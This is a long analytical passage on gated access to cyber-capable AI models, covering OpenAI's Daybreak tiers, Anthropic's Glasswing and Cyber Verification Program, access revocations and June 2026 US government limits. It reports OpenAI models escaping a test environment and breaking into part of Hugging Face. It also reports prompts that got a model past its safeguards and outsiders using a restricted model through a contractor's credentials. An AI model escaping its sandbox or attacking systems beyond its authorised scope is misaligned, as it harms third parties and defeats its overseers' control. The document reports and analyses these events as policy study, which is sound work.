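The next model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, came out in May for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how the access levels handled two requests. The first was for a working exploit of a publicly known flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked the request or offered safer help, such as a tool to detect vulnerable versions. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. The second request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only a defensive check, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack tool and tested it on a local copy.

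The second request named a website but included no evidence that the user was allowed to attack it. OpenAI had vetted the account but not the target. It acknowledged this in the same post, saying that wider access would require more confidence about which systems people were targeting and whether the work was authorised.

OpenAI released Blue and Red on 10 August as part of Daybreak, a set of security products it had launched in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Blue offered the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, and Red offered a new specialised model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards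 and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

Blue made almost no difference in this test because it relaxes the separate systems that screen requests but leaves the model's own refusal training in place. The test covered only advanced requests of the sort OpenAI reserves for Red, so it is weak evidence about Blue's value for everyday defence. The result still shows why OpenAI trained a separate model for Red. Apple can grant an app a function by adding a line to a profile, but OpenAI could not get the more permissive behaviour just by changing an account's settings.

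The specialised models have become more capable as well as more permissive. OpenAI did not intend the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at cyber work than GPT-5.5. By June, an updated version scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits in one test, but worse in another that also graded its written reports.

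OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November and says it beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). That makes vetting more important, because someone who gets GPT-6 Cyber under false pretences gains abilities that a jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra would not provide. In May, an attacker who got past the refusals of ordinary GPT-5.5 would have had roughly the same abilities as an approved user of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

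Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. According to Johnson, the model found at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and developed exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

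Vetting customers does not remove the danger that the model itself will go beyond what they asked for. During the summer, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository for AI code. A company with permission to test its own network could similarly find that the model had attacked someone else's. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as staying within the scope researchers set.

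### Who can join

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, and secure their account before OpenAI checks their identity. The setup requires two secure ways to sign in and turns off passwords and codes sent by text or email. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device whose secret key cannot be copied. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet this requirement. OpenAI also uses signed information from the device to check its model, and currently rejects two models made by TrustKey.

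This requirement addresses the risk that someone other than the person who passed an identity check may later use the account. Attackers could copy the leaked Android platform keys and use them anywhere, but they would need the device itself to use this kind of key. However, honest users can lock themselves out. Recovering an account involves a 48-hour wait, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. OpenAI first gave existing members until 1 September to comply, then moved the deadline to 1 October.

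Members have to keep meeting these conditions. They can lose their approval if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a qualifying key. To regain it, they have to correct the settings, verify their identity again, and go through another review.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different procedure for organisations. An administrator submits a form about the organisation and its planned work. Persona, an outside verification company, then emails the named contact to verify the business, and OpenAI separately checks eligibility and suitability. The application form also mentions a check of the applicant's identity document. This process should be harder to fool than Apple's enterprise enrolment in 2019, which often failed to establish that applicants belonged to the businesses they named.

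The approval specifies the tier, the models, the users and the part of the organisation's OpenAI account that may use them. Organisations with Red access must make employees sign in through a central company login. GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval and, by default, accepts API requests only from internet addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI's criteria leave more room for judgement than its statements in April suggested. OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security vendor can demonstrate this ability much more easily than a student or a lone researcher. Buying a subscription or signing a commercial contract doesn't guarantee approval.

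OpenAI also says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, but its help pages don't list those regions. Applicants may therefore buy a security key and complete the setup before learning that their location makes them ineligible.

The tiers open different models:

| Model | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
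| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Only for customers who already have it |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval for this model |

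Independent researchers are at a disadvantage. They can use the newest general models, but Blue reduces refusals only on older ones. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were open to approved individuals. It now accepts applications for Red only from businesses and other organisations, though a few individuals may have access as an exception.

OpenAI has kept changing the rules since GPT-6 Cyber came out. It added the two GPT-6.2 models but offers reduced refusals on them only under Red. An earlier version of its help page reserved reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra for Red users, but Blue users can now get them if their organisation has Red. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from the API on 1 February 2027.

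### A request through the API

Suppose a bank has approval for Red. Its security team wants GPT-5.6-Cyber to check, on the bank's own test server, whether a patch stops a known exploit. Four things have to be in place:

1. OpenAI has approved the bank's API organisation, the account under which the bank's software uses OpenAI's models. This changes nothing by itself, because all the Daybreak controls start switched off.
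2. An owner of that API organisation has enabled Red for a particular project. The default project isn't eligible, and someone who owns only the project can't change the setting. The change can take about 15 minutes to work.
3. The team's software uses a key from that project. A key from one of the bank's other projects doesn't carry the permission.
4. The request names the model, `gpt-5.6-cyber`, and sets the field `access_programs.cyber` to `daybreak_red`.

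The model and the Daybreak level are separate choices. Selecting Red doesn't switch the request to a cyber model, and a bank needs approval for GPT-6 Cyber before it can use it. If the team wanted reduced refusals on the general model GPT-6 Sol, it would have to set the field to `daybreak_blue`, even though the bank has Red access.

If the team leaves the field out, the request gets standard safeguards from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, while earlier models default to the highest Daybreak level available. Omitting the field can therefore produce a refusal from one model and an exploit from another, so it is safer to set it every time. A team can set it to `standard` to keep the normal refusals.

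OpenAI's approval works much like the allowlist in an Apple provisioning profile, and the field in the request works like the app's claim, except that the software makes a new claim with each request. The newer default is better for security because if the bank's programmers mistakenly use the approved project for another internal tool, that tool won't get reduced refusals on newer models unless its requests include the field. But a thief with the project's key could add the field. The list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber gives some protection against that.

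The sequence is similar in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A workspace owner enables Daybreak for particular roles, and each user then turns on a switch that is off by default. Customers can also get Daybreak through Amazon's cloud service, Bedrock, but they still need OpenAI's approval.

### What approval does not remove

Even a user with Red can run into several remaining safeguards:

- The model may refuse a request because of its training.
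- OpenAI's automated checks may block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model.
- OpenAI's usage policies and Cyber Abuse Policy still apply.
- OpenAI continues to monitor for misuse and can suspend access.

In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue "removes" the system-level guardrails on GPT-5.6 Sol. In its current help pages, OpenAI says only that Daybreak reduces some blocks and that safety messages can still appear under Red. The help pages are the better guide for customers because they are newer and describe specific errors.

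This makes it hard for customers to know whether they have the access they applied for. OpenAI suggests checking by asking for a local demonstration of a known exploit, but warns that a refusal doesn't prove the customer lacks access. They may have chosen the wrong project or reached a limit that applies to everyone.

OpenAI has described its monitoring only in general terms. It uses classifiers to detect misuse, and GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often for high-risk requests. OpenAI also encourages Daybreak customers to use a Codex mode that reviews any action needing extra permissions before it runs and can block destructive actions. The participant terms let OpenAI demand more documents or assurances at any time but don't include an audit schedule. Apple, by comparison, re-verifies enterprise members at each renewal.

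Monitoring led to a dispute in the autumn. Johnson reports that OpenAI told members it would use data from Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", including their safeguards against misuse, even if the user had opted out of sharing data. Security researchers often work on unpublished flaws, and some feared that OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, said that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only for safety. This addresses the complaint about competition, but members who opt out of training still can't stop OpenAI from using their sessions for safety.

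Zero data retention limits what OpenAI keeps of a customer's requests, which conflicts with OpenAI's need to monitor how people use their access. OpenAI warned in April that customers with this arrangement might face limits on the more permissive models because it would have less visibility into their use. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so organisations have to arrange it separately. Those that already have it and want GPT-6 Cyber through the API generally also need to set up Private Safety Processing. The name suggests a way to run safety checks without the usual storage, but OpenAI's onboarding guide doesn't explain how it works.

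### Forbidden uses and work for clients

Under the participant terms, organisations may use the programme only for legitimate, authorised defensive work by their own staff. OpenAI forbids unauthorised access, credential theft, social engineering and denial-of-service attacks, among other things. It allows authorised security testing, research and education, as long as they don't target live systems without permission or enable real-world harm. Organisations must tell OpenAI if the information on their application changes or they suspect someone has misused their access.

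A customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of these terms and a third party makes a claim. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. This gives companies a strong reason to supervise their own staff, whom they can observe much more easily than OpenAI can. It could also deter small security firms that can't afford unlimited liability.

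Additional terms for government users forbid offensive operations and allow only defensive work that supports an approved government mission, environment or protected infrastructure. Contractors may use the programme only to support that work.

OpenAI addresses use by third parties more explicitly than Apple's enterprise programme did when Clearview gave its app to customers. Companies can't resell Daybreak, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. They may test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission. But the onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services" from internal use, so a consultancy that sells penetration tests appears to need more than ordinary approval, even when its client has agreed to the test.

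OpenAI announced the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program in June and expanded it in August. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names Accenture, IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the partners. Partners can use the models in their products and client work, but the clients don't get direct access. Each partner and client agree on what the partner may test. OpenAI says the safeguards "can include" identity checks, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, so it isn't clear which are mandatory. The arrangement lets one approved company protect many others, but OpenAI has to rely on that company to check that each client owns the systems it wants tested.

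### The August 2026 revocations

About a week after OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, some individuals lost their access. Three of them described the loss in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, and one said it happened on 19 August.

The person who started the thread had used the programme for more than a month when the models disappeared without an email or other warning. The website showed the original verification page, as if the user had never applied. Support staff blamed a technical issue affecting a limited number of users and advised the person to apply again. The new application failed, with a message that OpenAI could not verify the user's identity or that the account was ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result.

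Two others in the thread had similar experiences. One could no longer open old chats that had used the Blue model in Codex. The other exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support system, turned on the extra account security and verified again, but never learned what had changed. These reports all describe a lack of warning or explanation, but they don't show how many people lost access, and OpenAI's help page doesn't give a figure.

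OpenAI later apologised on that page and said it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. This wording suggests that OpenAI had approved those accounts by mistake and withdrew access on purpose after finding the error. If so, some of those affected may have lived in regions where Daybreak was never supposed to be available. That would explain why people approved in July failed the same process in August, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

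The withdrawal was much more precise than Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate, because it removed one permission and left ordinary ChatGPT accounts alone. It was also immediate, since the models run on servers that OpenAI controls. But the people affected still suddenly lost a tool they used for work, though they had done nothing to cause it.

They also had few ways to challenge it. OpenAI asked them to reapply under its current rules, without any guarantee of approval. Those who had trouble could reply to OpenAI's email. Support staff can help with technical faults, but they can't grant access, override a verification decision or give details of the checks behind it. Someone who fails verification can try again only if the website offers another attempt. For iPhone features in the EU, Apple must give reasons for a refusal and offer an internal review, but OpenAI's help pages describe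 no equivalent appeal for individuals.

Organisations are somewhat better off because they can ask their OpenAI account team to check an eligibility decision that looks wrong. The participant terms still let OpenAI suspend or end their access at its sole discretion and without a refund. An individual whose application fails can keep using the ordinary models with their standard safeguards, apply to another developer, or use an open-weight model, which they can run on their own computer without anyone's approval.

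## Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

OpenAI let individuals apply for its programme from the start, but Anthropic at first chose who received its strongest cyber model. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public, and gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications and now has three access tiers.

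### The chosen organisations

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because, in testing, the model had found and exploited serious software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block such work in a public release, and it wanted the makers of important software to fix their products before attackers had a similar model.

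The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Apple and Google. Apple and Google, which decide what others may do on a phone, depended on Anthropic's decision for their own access to the model. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

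On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

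This is a reasonable way to ration a scarce tool, since fixing a widely used program protects everyone who runs it. But the choice rested on Anthropic's own estimates. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate programme, while the launch announcement offered security companies that Anthropic had left out no way to apply.

Being left out could hurt a security company commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that success in the security business used to depend mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, and now also depends on access to models. The launch partners included the security vendors CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which gained an advantage over any competitor without access.

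Anthropic also sells a security product, Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that these scans now ran on Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Partners' products using the same model were still "coming soon". The delay may only reflect the time partners needed to build them. Still, Anthropic was deciding when competitors could use a model that its own product already used, much as Apple decides when competing watches and headphones can use features that its own already have.

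### Discoveries and fixes

By early June, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities for April to July. This figure came from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times as high. Outsiders can't easily check either number, because partners can find and patch flaws in their own software without announcing it.

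Some independent evidence suggests a large increase in disclosed flaws. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), a count of public vulnerability records for the research institute Epoch AI, reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing fits Glasswing, but other AI tools were also improving, so the count doesn't show how many of the flaws Mythos found.

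Outsiders can see more of Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. *About this dashboard* explains that Anthropic keeps a public ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding's details. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This lets Anthropic prove what it found and when, without revealing unfixed flaws to attackers.

In November VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, reviewed this ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings in total but had put only 7,349 on the ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the listed findings:

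| Status on the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Duplicates | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

Between early September and early November, Anthropic's total findings grew by nearly 12,000, but the number marked fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity called the results "a staggering failure".

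The gap is real, but the figure of 217 understates the number of repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws that maintainers patched after Anthropic reported them, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, so maintainers were known to have patched about 12%. In May, less than six months earlier, the dashboard showed 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or about 6% (quoted in Openwall, 2026).

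Much of the delay comes from people having to check what the model finds. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its backlog at its initial pace. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked to receive everything.

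That moves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he analysed, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine were still undecided. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

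Vetting a model's users therefore does not guarantee that their work makes anyone safer. A list of unrepaired flaws is dangerous, and someone else may find the same flaws first. VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 published flaws it credited to Anthropic, which is reassuring but is weak evidence about flaws that are still secret. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

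### Unapproved users of Mythos Preview

On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group outside Glasswing had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group met in a private online forum and gained access to the model with the credentials of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

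Fortune (2026) reports that, besides using the credentials, the group guessed where to find the model from knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. Bloomberg's source said the group used the model regularly, but not for cyberattacks, and still had access at the time of the report.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or anything outside that environment. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), also mentioned the incident but relied on a Reuters report.

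Bloomberg's evidence makes the access very likely, although Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating. These accounts don't give the investigation's outcome or establish how many people used the model, when their access ended or whether anyone else got in the same way. The claim that the group did nothing harmful comes from a source close to its activities, so it deserves some caution.

Vetting Glasswing's partners could not have prevented this, because the contractor worked for Anthropic. The contractor's employee apparently had legitimate credentials for other work, and the group seems to have used them for two weeks without Anthropic stopping it. A gatekeeper needs to watch its own suppliers as closely as its customers. The phone makers' leaked platform keys had already shown that careful rules for outsiders do little good if an insider loses control of a credential.

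### From a list to applications

Anthropic could not expand Glasswing indefinitely by picking organisations one at a time. In June it predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced cyber tools.

Anthropic already had a programme that could take applications. According to its help site, the original Cyber Verification Program was free and offered a single level of access to the Opus and Sonnet models, but not to Mythos. In an approval email from September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told an applicant that it had adjusted the account's safeguards to allow the uses described in the application. The safeguards would no longer block dual-use work such as basic penetration testing by default. The approval covered one Anthropic "organization", an account with its own identifier,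 so a company with several had to apply for each.

Anthropic combined the two programmes on 6 October, as described in its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). All three tiers include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. A volunteer who maintains an open-source library can therefore use the same Mythos model as a bank's attack team, but will have more requests blocked. OpenAI, by contrast, offers its specialised cyber models only in its higher tier.

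Glasswing members moved to the highest tier, Specialized Access, and did not need new approval for current models. New applicants for that tier face an in-depth review that Anthropic conducts with the US government.

### The three tiers

Each tier allows more offensive work than the last, and the two higher tiers limit how many people may do it. Anthropic sets out these terms on its current help page:

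| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploits, offensive tools | Authorised tests of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| User limit | None by default for organisations | 75 | 25 |
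| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To qualify for Specialized Access, a power company must be authorised to test power grids and must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a grid is not enough to qualify, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical infrastructure.

Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one can use the lower one while they wait, so delays harm them less than they harm developers waiting for an Apple entitlement. In October Anthropic aimed to respond to every application within seven business days. It now has separate targets and warns Red Team applicants that high demand is slowing reviews.

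Activities still forbidden under Specialized Access include mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world and election interference, as well as the denial-of-service attacks and extortion already mentioned. Anthropic also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent. Attackers can avoid that rule by not stating their intent, so it is likely to catch only careless people. The programme changes only the cyber safeguards, and those for subjects such as biology stay in place.

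### Evidence and security controls

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also supply their legal name, address and registration number. For Defense Access, applicants then describe their security work and accept the terms.

Red Team Access requires evidence of relevant work as well, and the evidence depends on the applicant:

- A company's internal red team has to prove that the company has a security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must name the team and its leader and confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. It also needs professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
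- A security firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a testing accreditation or recent credit for finding a published vulnerability.
- A smaller firm that has none of these must have been registered for at least a year and have public information about its services. It also needs at least two certified testers and a recent report, contract document or client reference.
- A government team must name its leader, confirm that its tests are authorised and show evidence of its skills.

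Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and asks that the name on it match the applicant's. These checks should stop many impostors like those who obtained Apple enterprise certificates by using a real company's business number. They establish competence better than honesty, since a skilled criminal could also have found the published vulnerability that an applicant cites as proof of skill.

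Applicants must also attest that they have certain security controls. Defense Access applicants must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the secrets that let their software use the model) at least every seven days. Red Team applicants must have sign-in methods that resist phishing, accounts on a company domain, devices the organisation controls, limits on outbound network traffic and background checks on staff. Specialized Access adds a single company login and managed devices with malware protection.

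Anthropic's instructions about API keys are inconsistent. It asks organisations applying for the two higher tiers to replace their keys every seven days, but its setup instructions for the Console, where customers manage API access, require these tiers to have keys turned off altogether. An organisation that follows only the first instruction may therefore find that its access doesn't work.

From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting static or long-lived API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing these keys with Workload Identity Federation, in which a customer's software proves its identity through the customer's own identity system. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) explains that the software then receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. A thief could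 still misuse this credential, but only until it expires.

### Workspaces, roles and the user limit

After a large organisation is approved, an administrator still has to turn on access, and can limit it to the people who need it. For example, a bank that uses the Console might have approval for both Defense and Red Team Access. An administrator creates a separate workspace for the red team, adds the people who need it and turns on Red Team Access for that workspace. The Console lists any technical requirements the workspace fails to meet, and access stays inactive until the workspace meets them.

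The administrator can give the bank's incident-response staff Defense Access in another workspace, while everyone else keeps the normal safeguards. The administrator cannot give access to the default workspace. On Enterprise plans, administrators assign access to a custom role instead of a workspace, and the built-in roles don't include it.

This separation protects the bank from its own mistakes, since a programmer working on a customer-service chatbot in another workspace doesn't get a model that will write exploits. Smaller companies have less protection because on a Team plan Defense Access turns on automatically for every user and the company can't restrict it to its security staff.

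For the two higher tiers, the Console also counts users, including every administrator of the organisation, even one who never does security work. Red Team Access has a limit of 75 users, which a company with 70 testers and five administrators would reach exactly. If the company adds a sixth administrator, bringing the total to 76, every workspace loses its access under the programme until the company is back within the limit.

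This mechanism works without anyone at Anthropic noticing a problem or deciding on a punishment. It is also blunt, because one personnel change can interrupt the work of 70 people who did nothing wrong. Apple's revocation of Facebook's certificate had a similar effect, but here the affected company can restore access itself by removing a user.

The limit controls the number of accounts but does not control how people use them. Companies may add only members of the team named in their application, but Anthropic cannot tell from a seat count whether a new user belongs to that team or whether two people are sharing one account, although phishing-resistant sign-in makes sharing harder. Anthropic can measure the number of seats and the age of a key, but it largely has to trust the customer's word that background checks were done and tests were authorised.

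### Work for customers

A vetted organisation may initially use its access only for its own code, products and infrastructure. Independent bug-bounty research also counts as internal use, provided the researcher isn't working for a client. Security firms need separate approval for each service or product they offer to customers. This requirement addresses the kind of use outside the organisation that Facebook's enterprise certificate allowed. Anthropic divides these customer offerings into three types.

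In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model. A client might hire the firm to test its network and receive a report reviewed by staff, but the client never enters prompts or sees the model's raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for these services.

In a constrained product, customers use software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. A code scanner that returns only suggested patches could be one. Anthropic was not yet accepting such products in October, but now considers them for Defense Access if data retention is on.

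An unconstrained product gives customers more control, for example by letting them write their own prompts. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for such products. If it did, each customer could have nearly the same power as the vetted firm without going through the same checks.

The distinction depends on how much a customer can steer the model. In its August announcement, Anthropic argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. Someone who can only receive a patch cannot ask for an exploit. This is a sound reason to treat products differently, but restricting the output does not remove all the risk. An attacker who submits another organisation's code to a scanner could learn where its flaws are, so the provider still has to check who owns the code.

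Only firms that already have internal access can apply. Applicants must explain how their offering works and what customers receive, give a security contact, and name a company officer who will sign off. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week. Firms that serve customers without approval break the terms and can lose their place in the programme.

These rules give a small consultancy a clearer route to client work than OpenAI's do. OpenAI handles such work through a partner programme whose named members include very large companies, while any organisation in Anthropic's programme can apply to offer a managed service. However, Anthropic approves the service, not each client, so it relies on the consultancy to confirm that clients have the right to order the tests.

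### Data retention and its exemptions

Anthropic normally requires everyone in the programme to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. For security researchers, this can mean leaving details of unpatched flaws with another company. But a single request often looks harmless, so Anthropic may need earlier ones to recognise an attack.

Organisations that already have an exemption for Claude Fable or Claude Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work only. Anthropic tells customers on Amazon's Bedrock service to ask their account team about an exemption, but its help page doesn't list the criteria. Large customers with a dedicated contact may find it easier to get an exemption than independent researchers do.

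Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of automated safety warnings, which the programme requires by default. Anthropic therefore currently offers the programme there only to organisations exempt from data retention, the customers whose activity it is least able to examine. Anthropic presumably trusts these organisations more, but anyone who stole their credentials would also benefit from the lack of records.

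Anthropic plans a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This could preserve a record for investigations without giving Anthropic a collection of its customers' unpublished flaws. The record's usefulness for audits will depend on whether Anthropic can access it when needed and whether a dishonest customer can delete it first.

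### Refusal and withdrawal

In October Anthropic listed reasons why it might refuse an organisation. The organisation's main business might not be defensive, or Anthropic might be unable to verify what it does. Anthropic also considered whether someone could divert the capability to other uses, or whether a government could force the organisation to hand over access. It was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

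These factors go well beyond identity. An honest company could fail because of the country it operates in, and further certificates would not change that. The current help page does not list these factors. It allows unsuccessful applicants to reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but describes no independent appeal. Applicants keep any lower tier Anthropic has approved and can still use the public models.

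Anthropic also reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. The October version lacked the condition about violations. The newer wording gives customers slightly more protection, but Anthropic still decides whether a violation has occurred.

Narrowing access lets Anthropic respond to a minor problem without cutting off an entire company. It could, for example, move a red team down to Defense Access, which would stop the offensive work but let the company continue to investigate attacks. However, Anthropic does not promise to use the mildest effective measure or to give notice before it acts. Its approval also does not protect customers from decisions made outside Anthropic, such as the US government directive that suspended access to Mythos 5 in June.

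## US government limits on who could use new models in June 2026

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI largely decided for themselves who could use their strongest models. That month the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. The government also asked OpenAI to release its next model only to a small group of customers. Most of these limits were gone by 9 July, but the government kept a role in later releases.

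### The executive order of 2 June

The government already tested some models by agreement with their developers. In May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). President Donald Trump planned to sign a broad order on AI and security on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". The delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders, including his former AI adviser David Sacks (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

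On 2 June, Trump signed a narrower order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It requires agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners.

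All of this is voluntary, and by its own terms the order does not authorise a mandatory licence. It also creates no legally enforceable rights, so a company left off a list of trusted partners could not sue under it. Agencies had 60 days to design the framework, which did not yet exist when the government intervened later in June.

### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and Mythos 5 had fewer. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return* cites a Wall Street Journal report that conversations between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House helped prompt what followed.

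At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any "foreign person" in the United States, including its own employees. It reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users, including those the letter did not cover.

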